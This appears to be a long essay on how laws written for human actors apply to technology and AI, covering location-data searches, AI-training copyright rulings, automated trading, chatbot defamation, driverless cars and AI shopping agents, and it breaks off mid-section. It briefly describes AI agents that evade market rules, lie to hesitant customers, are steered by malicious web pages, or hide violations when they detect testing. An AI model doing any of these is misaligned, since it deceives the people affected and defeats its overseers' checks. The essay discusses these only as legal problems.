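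Kerr's *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) explains decisions like these as attempts to preserve a balance. When a new technology makes it much easier for the police to gather evidence, judges tend to tighten the rules, and when it makes crime easier to hide, they loosen them. For example, the Court decided in 1925 that police could search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it contained illegal goods, partly because the driver could leave before they got one. On this theory, a rule whose wording stays the same can give the police more or less power as technology changes, so judges who want to preserve the rule's effect may have to change its wording.

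The theory describes much of the case law well, and it gives the argument from aggregation a legal basis. It helps less in deciding a particular case, because someone has to choose which balance to preserve. The United States had no modern police forces when it adopted the Fourth Amendment in 1791, and by 1980 detectives had cars, radios and wiretaps. Judges also have to assume that the old balance was a good one, though it may only have reflected what the police could afford. Kerr accepts that judges adjust the rules but rejects the mosaic theory, because he thinks they should classify each step of an investigation separately.

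The four dissenters in *Carpenter* made several of these points. Justice Anthony Kennedy argued that the records belonged to the phone companies, and that bank and credit card records could reveal just as much about someone's life. Since the 1970s the Court had let the police obtain bank records without a warrant, reasoning that customers who share information with a bank accept the risk that the bank will pass it on. Kennedy called the majority's distinction "unprincipled and unworkable" and its seven-day line arbitrary.

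### Two hours in Virginia

The Court dropped the seven-day line eight years later, in a case that began when a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

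In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search. The government had argued that so short a period reveals little. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, answered that a trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can take less than two hours. More fundamentally, the Court has never made the Fourth Amendment depend on how much the police find, so an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the house.

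Kagan also used the line-drawing problem against the government. If the police could have six hours of data without a warrant, could they ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Would federal and state officers investigating the same crime get six hours each? The majority avoided these questions by looking at the database the police were drawing on, which covered all of a user's movements. On this approach, picking out two hours makes the search more convenient for the police but no less intrusive.

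Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but only because he considered the location records Chatrie's property. He asked why tracking a man digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer could follow him for just as long without a warrant. The best answer in Kagan's opinion is that an officer has to decide to follow someone before that person goes anywhere. Nobody suspected Chatrie before the robbery, and police could not go back and follow him afterward, however much they spent. This is a stronger reason than the low cost of the data, because it identifies something the police could not do before.

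Alito, in dissent, thought the majority had replaced one line-drawing problem with another. Card payments also leave a detailed trail that the police can consult, and they can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist just as well as phone location data can. He asked whether the police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Venmo payments. The majority limited its ruling to phone location data and didn't explain how to classify other records. So the police no longer have to count hours when they ask for phone locations, but they don't know which other databases courts will treat the same way.

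The decision doesn't mean the police acted illegally. They had a warrant, and the Court left the appeals court to decide whether it was valid. Google had already made this kind of request impossible in July 2025 by moving the data onto users' devices.

### Cameras that read license plates

Roadside cameras that read license plates are the clearest test of what *Chatrie* means for other databases. Flock Safety, the leading supplier, sells police departments cameras that photograph every passing car, along with software for searching the results. An officer may stand on a corner and write down license plates all day without a warrant, but one search of the network can cover far more corners than any police force could staff. In May 2025, officers in Texas looking for a woman who had reportedly given herself an abortion searched 83,000 cameras, some in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff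 said they were worried about her safety.

Courts had nearly always found that these searches didn't involve the Fourth Amendment. In June 2025, a federal judge in Ohio decided that plate readers weren't yet comparable to the phone records in *Carpenter*, according to the case note *N.D.Ohio*. On January 27, 2026, two drivers lost a civil suit against Norfolk, Virginia, whose cameras had photographed one of their cars 475 times and the other 325 times in four and a half months (WHRO, 2026). In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the judge found that the constitutional balance still favored the city, but accepted that it "could conceivably tip the other way" as cameras became more numerous and more capable.

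On October 1, 2026, three months after *Chatrie*, a federal judge in Oklahoma reached the opposite result. Tulsa County Deputy Freddie Alaniz had looked up a car only because it had California plates, entering "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reasons. Reason's *Despite a Notable Victory in Oklahoma* (2026) notes that Alaniz hadn't seen a traffic violation. The search produced a month of data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. In *United States v. Kyle*, a drug trafficking case, Judge Sara Hill ruled that the deputy had needed a warrant and threw out the evidence. Smalley's *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* (2026) reports that Hill relied on *Chatrie* repeatedly and that the ruling was one of the first of its kind by a federal judge.

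The number of sightings doesn't explain why Norfolk's drivers lost and the Oklahoma defendant won:

| Records | Average locations per day | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma defendant's car | About 2 | Public roads with cameras, in several states |
| Most-photographed car in the Norfolk suit | About 3.5 | Public roads with cameras, in one city |
| Carpenter's phone | 101 | Nearly everywhere, to within an area of 1/8 to 4 square miles |
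| Google's Location History | 720 | Nearly everywhere, to within about 20 meters |

The Oklahoma data came from a wider area, but the larger difference is that Hill could rely on *Chatrie*. If taking even a small extract from a large database can be a search, fifty sightings may be enough. A court that still looks for a record of the whole of someone's movements, as the Norfolk court did, will find both sets of license plate data too limited.

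*Chatrie* also gives the police an argument. It distinguished *Knotts* partly because a car on a public road is in plain view, and plate cameras see only public roads. In November 2026, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to follow Hill, reasoning that a camera gives only a "snapshot" of a car and that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on the road. In his view, a court also may not "speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities" (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Both judges can find support in the Supreme Court's opinion. Lewis's point about how little data the cameras keep is the weaker part of his ruling, because *Chatrie* rejected the idea that collecting a small amount of information can't be a search.

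Judges are usually right to decide cases on current facts, but surveillance networks can grow in small steps. A city adds cameras a few at a time, and a department connects its system to its neighbors' one agreement at a time. If each court considers only whether the latest addition matters, the network can become very large without any court weighing the whole. The Norfolk ruling at least leaves room for a later court to look again. The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes a brief filed there arguing that police pool these sightings in sprawling, linked databases. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* likewise asked the court to judge the program by what it can do. Both groups filed in April, before *Chatrie* made that argument much easier.

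### Is training a model like reading?

Copyright lawyers are having a similar argument about books. Someone who reads a thousand novels and then writes one owes the earlier authors nothing beyond the price of the books. An AI company trains a language model to predict the text of millions of books, then sells access to the model, which can write. If training is like reading, the rule for readers would seem to let companies train on books without owing authors anything beyond that price either.

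Reading a book and training a model on it differ under copyright law, which restricts copying. A person who reads a book doesn't copy it, even by remembering it well, but a company has to make digital copies to train a model. In the United States, the company therefore needs a defense, usually fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative," meaning that it does something new with the work.

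In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair. He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer, and said it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they recalled a book or drew on it in their own writing. The writers suing Anthropic had warned that models would flood the market with rival books. Alsup likened this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works, which he said isn't a harm that copyright law prevents.

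In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company but rejected the comparison to teaching children to write, which he said is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. Chhabria thought this kind of harm, market dilution, could often defeat a fair use defense. New authors would probably suffer more than famous ones, because readers look for famous authors by name. Meta won because the thirteen authors suing it offered no real evidence of dilution.

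Alsup and Chhabria agreed that training is highly transformative but disagreed about the fifth step of the aggregation argument. Alsup treated the model's output as a large number of lawful books, while Chhabria treated the large number itself as the harm. Neither ruling binds other courts. Anthropic settled in September 2025, before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, over millions of pirated copies it had downloaded for its library. Alsup had refused to excuse those copies, and here the comparison with people hurt the company's case because a human reader may not steal books either.

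In a report on generative AI training a month earlier, the US Copyright Office had taken the same view of the comparison as Chhabria. It said that people retain only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training uses perfect copies and produces a model that can create "at superhuman speed and scale." It added that even a student who wants to learn may not copy every book in the library. The Office endorsed the idea of market dilution but acknowledged that courts had not yet explored it. It also expected some training to be fair use, depending on what the company copied, where it got the copies and what the model was for.

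### Whether dilution should count

Copyright law gives Chhabria some support. Since at least 1994, the Supreme Court has told judges assessing the market factor to ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became "unrestricted and widespread," which requires them to consider the combined effect of many such acts. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, applied that approach to photocopying the same year, in a case against the oil company Texaco. A Texaco scientist had copied eight journal articles to keep in a file. The court ruled against the company and stressed that it had several hundred researchers and a systematic practice of copying. The court expressly left open how it would treat a single scientist copying for personal use.

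But the photocopies in that case substituted for the journals themselves. Most of what a language model writes doesn't copy anyone's book, and copyright has never protected a romance novelist from other people's romances. A rule against dilution would protect authors from competition, and Alsup thought the law didn't do that. Each author can also show almost no harm from the copying of their own book, because a model trained on millions of books would write about as well if any one of them were missing. The dilution comes from all the copying together. This is Sentelle's sum of zeros again, except that here whether each part is lawful depends on how a court views the total.

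A law could deal with that by requiring companies to pay into a common fund, without anyone having to show what a particular book contributed. Fair use is a poor tool for this because it usually gives a yes or no answer for a particular work. Chhabria's theory is a persuasive account of what might go wrong in the market, but a legislature could turn it into a workable rule more easily than a judge could.

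Copyright law has also been lenient toward bulk copying by machines. Google scanned millions of library books without permission so that people could search them, and the Second Circuit held in 2015 that this was fair use. The court reasoned that the copies didn't replace the books because Google showed users only short snippets. A person who photocopied an entire library would have had a much harder time. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, argued in *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016) that American courts had come close to exempting reading by machines from copyright, and worried that this would reward companies for copying in bulk. Applying the same copyright rules to people and machines could therefore sometimes be stricter on machines than the existing law.

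Courts decided two other cases on grounds of ordinary competition or copying. In February 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair use defense from a startup that had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival search tool. The judge, Stephanos Bibas, reasoned that Ross wanted to compete directly with the service it was copying from. A human editor who copied the summaries for a rival product would have the same problem, so this result doesn't depend on speed or scale. The Third Circuit agreed in June 2025 to hear Ross's appeal. That November, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German songs because its models had memorized the lyrics. A person may memorize those lyrics without owing anyone money, but the court considered the memorized text inside the model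 a copy, largely because simple prompts could get the model to reproduce it.

### Acts that are harmless in people

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, extend the point about scale to AI systems generally. The paper surveys proposals to align these systems, or make them act as people intend, partly by having them obey the law. Under one version, an AI system would follow the legal rules that would apply to it if it were human. But some acts may be "harmless when taken by humans but socially noxious when taken by AI systems" that are much smarter, faster or more numerous. Most laws also assume ordinary human limits, and their drafters never considered the small decisions of billions of AI agents. For instance, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get around rules that stop people from manipulating financial markets.

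Kolt and colleagues also see an advantage in human rules. Complying with them might slow a system down, which would give people more time to notice a problem and intervene. Whether this works depends on the rule. If a bank transfer needs a human officer's signature, an AI system can't make transfers faster than officers can sign. A rule that just allows something, such as reading a competitor's posted prices, doesn't slow the system at all.

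Prohibitions generally work better at scale than permissions do. An AI system that sends a million fraudulent emails commits a million frauds, and existing law covers each one, though prosecutors may struggle to keep up. Permissions, however, were often written without limits because the effort of using them was enough to limit their use. Under public records laws in most American states, for example, anyone may ask a town for its documents, and the clerk has to respond. If a company's AI agent sent a lawful request to every town in the country every morning, each request would be one that a curious resident might have made, but the clerks could soon have no time for the residents.

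Kolt and colleagues suggest designing AI systems to respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. That could stop the agent in this example, because it could easily recognize that the law wasn't meant to let one requester occupy every clerk. This approach would help less if a million people each had an agent send one request. Each agent would be using the law as its drafters intended, and only the clerks would see the total.

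## Rules that assume a human mind, body or discretion

If one hunter shoots another dead, the shooter may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or no crime, depending on what the shooter knew and wanted. Homicide law therefore doesn't aim only at an effect, whoever or whatever causes it, and neither do many other rules. Price-fixing law applies only if competitors agreed, however high their prices are. Car safety rules assume that a driver has feet. Password systems assume that whoever logs in has permission, and fines for small offenses assume that the police will overlook most of them.

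When a machine does the act, the human feature that the rule relied on is missing, and somebody has to find a substitute.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to look for a human state of mind behind automated trades. Quoine ran an online exchange where people swapped cryptocurrencies, such as bitcoin for ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other users always had someone to trade with. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that made these offers. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped making offers, and the exchange's list of offers shrank over the next six days.

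Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software repeatedly checked whether they could still repay it, based on what ether would cost at the offers then listed. When hardly any offers were left, it calculated that the two might be unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

The best price available came from B2C2, an English company that also traded by software. Its program normally based its prices on other people's offers. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote it, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether for times when there were too few offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, when the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing out that Quoine's own terms called a completed order "irreversible."

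Quoine replied that the two customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The rule is easy to apply to a seller who notices that a buyer has misplaced a decimal point and says nothing. But nobody at B2C2 knew that these trades were happening. Read literally, the rule would never apply to anyone who trades by software, because people who don't know about a contract can't know about a mistake in it.

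Quoine suggested imagining that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange just before the deal. This resembles the test that replaces an algorithm with "a guy named Bob," and it would probably have favored Quoine, since two people face to face would have noticed a price 250 times too high. The majority of the judges called the exercise "wholly artificial." The traders had chosen to deal through programs and hadn't kept a right to review the results.

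The majority looked at the programmer instead. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so what B2C2's program did in 2017 depended on what Boonen had written earlier. The judges asked whether Boonen knew or should have known, when he set the fallback price, that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from such a mistake. They also considered anything he learned after writing the program and before the trades. A programmer who discovers a fault on an exchange and leaves the program running to exploit it would therefore lose such a case.

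The evidence suggested that Boonen had not set a trap. He wanted a fallback price mainly so that the software would keep running when the list was empty, and he lowered it twice before settling on 10. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently." The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

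Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority still asked what the other side knew, but it looked at the programmer's knowledge at an earlier time. This works if a program does only what somebody wrote. Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a model to maximize profit, and the model had learned to post absurd prices whenever an exchange showed signs of breaking down. It would exploit other people's mistakes far more systematically than Boonen's fallback did, possibly without any programmer knowing. The majority didn't have to decide such a case because it limited its reasoning to deterministic programs. Mance's approach handles such cases better because it doesn't require anyone to have known anything, but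 it could make traders less sure that a completed trade would stand.

### Judging programs without asking what they intended

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should stop looking for a state of mind when it deals with AI. Their main example is defamation. An American politician who sues over a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If someone asks a chatbot to list a senator's crimes and it invents some, probably nobody had that state of mind, so the senator would lose the case, however much damage the list did.

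Ayres and Balkin propose two substitutes for intent, both of which courts already use for people and companies. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it could ignore intent and ask whether the people who designed, ran or used the program took reasonable care. Where a human would break a rule only by acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from the people behind an AI system. Where a rule already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a trustee who manages someone else's money, those people would have to meet the same higher standard.

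They would therefore compare the chatbot to a defective product rather than a careless journalist. A court would look at how the company chose its training data, whether it tested for false accusations and filtered them out, and whether it warned users. They similarly suggest that, in copyright, a company that took reasonable steps to stop its model from reproducing other people's work could rely on fair use without defending every output.

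Ayres and Balkin would treat machines more strictly than people because the lenient standard for people exists to protect human freedom. In 2023, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't convict someone of making threats online without proving a guilty state of mind. The justices feared that people would otherwise keep quiet about things they had every right to say. A program has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin conclude that the lenient standard shouldn't apply to it. Asking whether a rule's justification still holds for machines is a good way to decide whether the rule should apply to them, though it depends on identifying all of the rule's justifications.

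Ayres and Balkin may have overlooked that liability can frighten the company that sells a program, even though it can't frighten the program. If OpenAI or Google had to pay for every careless error about a politician, the cheapest precaution might be to make their chatbots refuse to discuss politicians' crimes, including real ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a malicious speaker just because listeners wanted to hear the speech. That is true, but courts protect honest mistakes partly so that accurate reporting continues, and readers would lose accurate reporting if chatbots stopped answering. The proposal would also give a newspaper whose reporter carelessly accuses a senator more protection than a company whose chatbot does the same thing.

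The burden that a standard of reasonable care would place on companies depends on how strictly judges interpret it. In an early case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that the company had neither knowingly spread a falsehood nor been careless. If other judges are as lenient, the standard would put less pressure on companies than its supporters and critics expect.

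In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial," the view that machines can't have intentions because they don't have minds. They think courts have never needed to look inside a mind. In 1954, a court enforced a Virginia farmer's signed agreement to sell his farm, even though he said it had been a joke, because the buyer had reasonably taken it seriously. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company. Criminal courts infer people's purpose from how they act, for instance when someone keeps trying after a setback.

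To test whether AI systems behave this way, Gervais and Nay told an AI agent to build a small web server and then sabotaged its work with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In fifty trials, the agent almost never just repeated a command that had failed. Instead, it looked for another route. It never swapped the task for an easier one, even when it gave up.

This objection is partly mistaken, because one of the two substitutes that Ayres and Balkin offer is to attribute intentions to programs. The real disagreement is over how serious the wrong is. If a company tells an automated sales agent only to increase revenue, and the agent invents a new lie each time a customer hesitates, the company has been careless under a standard of reasonable care. Gervais and Nay could call the lies intentional and hold the company responsible for them, which might expose it to heavier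 damages. Calling the lies intentional seems to better describe what happened to the customers.

But Gervais and Nay's server experiment doesn't show that a court should go so far, because a person had set the agent's goal and it was clear who wanted the server built. Cases are harder when a person sets a lawful goal and the machine finds an unlawful way to reach it. In a second experiment, Gervais and Nay had two agents negotiate a software license with only broad instructions, to see whether the agents would come up with their own strategies. This is closer to the harder cases, although inventive bargaining is usually lawful.

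### A driver without feet

American car safety standards used to define the driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system." In November 2015, Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that writes the standards, how they applied to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Google wanted to leave out these controls because it feared passengers might override the software at the wrong moment.

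In its reply of February 4, 2016, the agency agreed that no passenger in such a car could be the driver. It treated the self-driving system as the driver, reasoning that the driver should be "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was doing the driving.

Counting the software as the driver solved only some of Google's problems. One standard required a foot control for the brakes, which software couldn't use, so the agency said it would have to amend the standard or grant an exemption. Other standards required the driver to be able to see certain warning lights and displays. A signal sent straight to the computer might serve the same purpose, but the agency had no test for whether a computer had "seen" a warning, so it couldn't confirm that Google's car complied. In 2022 the agency rewrote its crash-protection standards to cover vehicles without manual controls.

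Traffic police ran into the same difficulty. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn, but they had nobody to ticket. California had already passed a law to deal with this, but it didn't take effect until July 1, 2026. Officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice gives the department, which licenses the company, evidence of how the cars behave, rather than punishing a driver as an ordinary ticket does.

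California took a much bigger step on November 11, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

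A person who drove around those patrol cars could face a criminal charge, because California makes it an offense to willfully disobey a police officer's order. It would be hard to show that Waymo's car acted willfully. The state avoided that question by restricting the company's operations, much as Ayres and Balkin recommend.

Penalties for human drivers also assume that each driver has one body. California adds points to a driver's record for each violation and can suspend the license of someone who gets four points in a year. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, about as far as 20,000 Americans drive in a year at the average of about 13,500 miles each. If the state counted the software as one driver, it would reach four points quickly even if it broke the law far less often than people do. If the state counted each car as a driver, a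 suspension would stop only the car that broke the law, although the others run the same software and might do the same thing the next day.

Barring the whole fleet from one type of road is a sensible response to a fault that every car may share. No judge could bar all human drivers from freeways because a few ignored a closure. But the bar may send some passengers back to human drivers. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Regulators had to weigh this against how the cars behave around police and road crews, in encounters too rare to have much effect on a crash rate.

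### Who is shopping?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law from the 1980s, makes it illegal to access a computer without authorization. In an ordinary online store, the person who has permission to use an account is also the person who uses it. With Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, an AI agent can use the account instead. The agent, called the Assistant, is built into the browser and can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there when the customer tells it to.

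Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the Assistant, and sued in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service.

Amazon's case against Perplexity had support from a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, described in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The court ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that had logged in to Facebook with passwords its users had willingly shared. It held that a platform can withdraw a third party's permission even if the users approve, and that continuing after a demand to stop breaks the law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney took the same view of Perplexity. According to Engadget's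 *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon," and ordered it to stop while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4. It held that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, because the user had. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that no court had decided this question before. The judges examined how the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently." Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the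 same reason.

Amazon argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents," according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court left its decision in place on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and they sent the case back to the trial court for further proceedings.

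The outcome depends on whether Perplexity's Assistant is more like a personal shopper or a calculator. If a customer sends a personal shopper to a department store with a list and a credit card, the store can turn the shopper away, even if it would welcome the customer. But if the customer comes in person and uses a calculator to compare prices, the store has only one visitor. The Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant as more like the calculator. The Assistant therefore has a stronger position than a human helper might have, because legally there is no separate visitor for Amazon to exclude.

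The comparison with a calculator is a little strained, since a calculator doesn't choose which product to put in the basket, but there are good reasons to accept it. Breaking the federal law can be a crime, and if site owners could decide which tools count as intruders, the law might also cover ad blockers or the software that reads web pages aloud to blind people. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). Amazon also has other remedies, such as enforcing its terms of service as a contract or closing the accounts of customers who use agents.

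The distinction between Perplexity and Power Ventures may be hard to maintain, though. The Assistant works through a browser on the customer's own computer, and the judges' description suggests this mattered. An agent that ran entirely on its maker's servers and shopped while the customer slept would look more like Power's service. If courts drew the line there, whether a company was breaking the law would depend on an engineering choice that customers never notice.

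Treating the user as the one who acts would also make the user the intruder if a malicious web page tricked the agent into entering a part of a site that the user has no right to see. The user would have a good defense, because the federal law applies only to people who access a computer intentionally. A court would then have to decide whether anyone had intended the access, the same kind of question that troubled the judges in Singapore.

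### One drive, 52 programs

A speed limit seems like the easiest kind of rule for a machine to apply, because it only requires comparing a car's speed with a number, not judging what the driver was thinking. Lisa Shay and three colleagues tested this assumption in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013).

Researchers fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed during a commute of about an hour. They gave the speeds and the speed limits to 52 programmers with no legal training. Working alone, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The researchers told one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. They gave a third group a detailed written specification that had gone through legal review.

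For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued far more tickets than those written to follow its intent. Programs written from the specification agreed more closely with one another but still differed.

For example, suppose the speed limit is 65 miles an hour and six consecutive speed readings are 64, 66, 67, 65, 66 and 64.

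| What the program counts as a violation | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 65 | 3 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 65 | 2 |
| Any trip that includes a reading above 65 | 1 |
| Only speeds above 70 | 0 |

Each of these is a fair reading of a speed limit of 65. Legislators had never needed to specify whether ten minutes of speeding is one offense or hundreds, because an officer who stops a car writes one ticket. The officer also decides whether 67 is worth a stop, and whether to excuse a driver who was rushing a sick child to the hospital. The programmers had to settle these questions in advance for every driver.

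A police department would presumably write a specification, which the researchers' volunteers didn't have, so the range of results overstates how badly a real system would work. But whoever wrote the specification would be making choices that the legislature left to thousands of officers.

Even a clear speed limit has a different effect when a machine enforces it every time. Suppose the fine is $200 and the police catch one violation in a thousand. On average, a driver pays 20 cents per violation. If a machine catches every violation, the driver pays $200 for each, although the law's wording hasn't changed. Legislators often set penalties high because they know the police will catch few offenders. Traffic engineers have often set limits near the speed that 85 percent of drivers stay under, so they expected about one driver in seven to exceed them.

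Governments that use speed cameras have tended to adapt speeding rules instead of applying them unchanged. New York City's cameras issue a ticket only when a car is more than ten miles an hour over the limit. The fine is $50, much less than the usual penalty when an officer stops a speeding driver. The ticket goes to the car's owner and adds no points to anyone's license, which makes sense because the camera doesn't identify the driver.

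Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, worries about AI systems making this kind of "perfect enforcement" possible for laws in general. Officials today have limited time and miss most minor offenses. If AI agents caught all of them, people would find it much harder to resist an unjust law by disobeying it. Those who wanted to challenge a law in court might be punished before they could make their case. Whoever controlled the agents, whether a government or the company that built them, would also gain a great deal of power.

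Discretion also has drawbacks. An officer who can let drivers off can do so selectively, while a camera records speed regardless of the driver's race. Speeding kills people, so a legislature might welcome full compliance. These are reasons to choose strict enforcement openly, with a limit and a fine designed for it. Installing machines to enforce a rule that everyone understood to be loose also makes enforcement strict, but without any debate.

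### Two ways to deal with the missing human

Kolt describes two approaches to laws that depend on human characteristics. Lawmakers can adapt the legal concepts to AI, for instance by defining what it means for an algorithm to intend something, or how a "reasonable robot" would behave. Or they can keep the concepts unchanged and require developers to build AI systems that don't do anything that would be a legal wrong if a person did it.

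Kolt thinks the adapted concepts are necessary if AI agents are to have legal duties of their own. Giving them such duties would be a large change. O'Keefe and colleagues write in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the legal system "always aims its commands at human beings," even when its purpose is to protect animals. They propose imposing duties on AI agents directly, without giving the agents rights. Adapting the concepts would be slow, because intent serves different purposes in contract and criminal law, and one definition is unlikely to suit both.

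It is quicker to ask whether an act would be wrong if a person did it, and this works well when the act alone is enough to show the wrong. A person who drives around a police roadblock breaks the law, so a driverless car shouldn't do it either, and nobody has to decide who the driver is. Kolt warns that very capable systems might learn to hide their violations, particularly if they can tell when someone is testing them, but hidden violations are a problem for any rule.

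The method is less helpful when the wrong depends on a state of mind. A person who repeats a false charge against a senator usually isn't liable if they honestly believe it. Taken literally, the method would let a chatbot freely make up charges against senators, because it never knows that they are false. Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as the chatbot's knowledge, which would mean adapting the concept after all.

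The Singapore case is more encouraging. A person who sold ether for 250 times its price, and could see that the list of offers was nearly empty, ought to suspect that the buyer had made a mistake. The majority refused to judge completed trades by imagining the traders meeting on a trading floor, but that test makes more sense as an instruction to a programmer. Boonen could have programmed the software to pause whenever its price was far from that of the last trade. That would have avoided the lawsuit without making anyone else's completed trades less certain.

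The method has an odd result for speed limits. Driving at 67 mph in a 65 zone is a legal wrong when a person does it, so a driverless car would have to stay at or below 65 even when the traffic around it was doing 72. The engineers who chose 65 probably never expected anyone to obey the limit exactly.

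## How AI statutes define the automated act, and what eligibility law teaches

Lawmakers can avoid some of these puzzles by writing a separate law for automated systems, so that nobody has to decide what a program knew or whether a machine should overlook a driver going 67. But that law must still define when an act counts as automated, which is difficult because people and software now make many decisions together.

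Suppose 400 people apply for a job. A program ranks them by predicted job performance, and a manager approves the top 20 for interviews. The manager might read every résumé first or just glance at the list and click approve. In either case, the company and a rejected applicant could disagree about whether the manager or the program made the decision.

A statute's trigger definition, the words that decide which systems or decisions it covers, has to settle this. If the company hired in Berlin, New York and Los Angeles, it would have to deal with four very different ones:

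| Law | Trigger words | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law, Article 22 | "a decision based solely on automated processing" | Whether a person took part |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | How much the software's output counted |
| California's 2025 privacy rules | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | What the human reviewer did |
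| EU AI Act | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | How the software works |

### "Solely" and a credit score

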